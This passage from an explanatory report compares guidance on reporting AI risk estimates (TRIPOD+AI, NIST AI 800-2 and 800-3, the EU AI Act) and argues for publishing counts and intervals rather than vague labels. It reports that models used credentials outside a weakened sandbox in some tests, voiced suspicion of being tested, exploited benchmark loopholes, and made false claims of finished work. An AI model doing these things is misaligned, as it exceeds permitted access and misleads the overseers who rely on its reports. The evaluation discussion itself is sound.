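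### Duties and advice

Much of the existing guidance covers the same items, but little of it is legally binding.

| Document | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Advice for medical researchers | Reporting of models that predict individual risks |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Advice for AI evaluators | Statistical analysis of benchmark results |
| NIST AI 800-2, first public draft | Voluntary practices | Running and reporting automated benchmarks |
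| EU AI Act | Law | Assessing and reducing systemic risks from the most capable general-purpose models |
| EU general-purpose AI code of practice | Voluntary, with commitments for companies that sign | How to meet the AI Act's requirements |

The most detailed checklist comes from medicine. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, list 27 main items for studies that develop or test a prediction model. Several apply directly to per-case risk scores for AI systems:

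- the number of cases and outcome events in each analysis;
- performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups;
- whether researchers determined the outcome in the same way for every group;
- differences between the data used to build the model and the data used to test it;
- any recalibration after methods that change how common the event is in the data;
- where to find the study's protocol and registration, or a statement that it has none.

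Under a separate checklist, abstracts should also report the number of events and the confidence intervals. If developers adopted that rule, a system card's overview would have to give "34 and 73 flags in 54,218 tasks" instead of "roughly half as many".

TRIPOD+AI would need some changes for AI systems. It has an item on the qualifications of people who assess outcomes, but none specifically for the error rates of an automated judge. It also concerns individual predictions rather than event rates. Collins and colleagues stress that the checklist is a minimum for reporting and not a test of quality, so a study could report every item and still have used a biased sample. They chose the items through two rounds of expert surveys and a consensus meeting, which shows that many specialists consider the items important, but not that using the checklist improves models.

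In AI 800-3, NIST recommends that AI evaluators specify whether they are measuring accuracy on the fixed test questions or on similar questions in general, and that they disclose the assumptions behind their analysis. It also shows that the usual standard error makes intervals too wide when the claim concerns only the fixed questions, so specifying which accuracy is meant can narrow an interval as well as widen it.

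The draft of AI 800-2 recommends statistical analysis, sharing data and making suitably qualified claims. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports these practices but argues that averages can hide rare catastrophic failures. It also asks evaluators to report the worst outcomes and the spread of severity. This would be useful alongside an event rate, because 20 false claims about a finished spreadsheet and 20 about a finished database backup could have very different consequences.

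NIST also encourages evaluators to share transcripts of their tests. Public records from SWE-bench, the software-repair benchmark, let outsiders measure how much a newly discovered loophole had affected its results. Evaluators who can't publish transcripts can still describe the settings they used and how they checked for cheating.

The EU AI Act goes further by legally requiring companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the possibility of large-scale harm, to evaluate those models and to assess and reduce the risks. One way to show compliance is to follow the July 2025 code of practice. Its signatories commit to estimating the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk and to including the estimates in a report for the EU's AI Office.

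The code leaves the format of those estimates open, so a company can use a probability distribution, a numerical range or a label such as "moderate" without giving an event count or 95% interval. It focuses on risks such as biological weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control, so a modest rate of false claims about completed work would probably fall outside it. For that kind of harm, the sample report above goes well beyond what these documents legally require.

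### Precise figures and vague ones

Some people object that a precise figure makes a weak estimate look more reliable than it is. "11 per 100,000" looks like a measurement, although it depends on an untested assumption about the judge's sensitivity. Readers tend to remember the number and forget the assumption, and journalists may leave out the developer's caveats. This risk is greatest for severe events that have never occurred, where the figure may come almost entirely from the choice of statistical model.

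A vague description has a different fault, which is that no later result can clearly contradict it. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as "low" for Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from November 2026 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). It also published numbers from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an environment meant to contain the model). Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

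These percentages are much more useful to readers than "low". With about 1,800 scenarios, the 95% interval for 3.1% is roughly 2.4% to 4.0% if the scenarios are independent, so Mythos 5.2 may be no better than Opus 5.5 but is clearly better than Mythos 5. The percentages don't establish the rate in real use. Help Net Security also reports that the new model more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

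OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 are a better argument for publishing numbers. The system card gave a rate for each of 11 categories, so ten of the forecasts could later be shown to be too low. If the card had called all 11 risks "low", nobody could have discovered the errors or used them to improve the method.

The case for numbers is therefore stronger, as long as developers publish the counts and assumptions with them. When the evidence supports only a rough judgement, they can use a range that spans several powers of ten, or a label with a numerical definition. They can also decide in advance which result would change the label. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi criticises Anthropic's biological risk assessment for not making clear how high a score would have crossed the next threshold. A developer can publish that score before testing begins, even if it can't estimate the probability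 of a biological attack.
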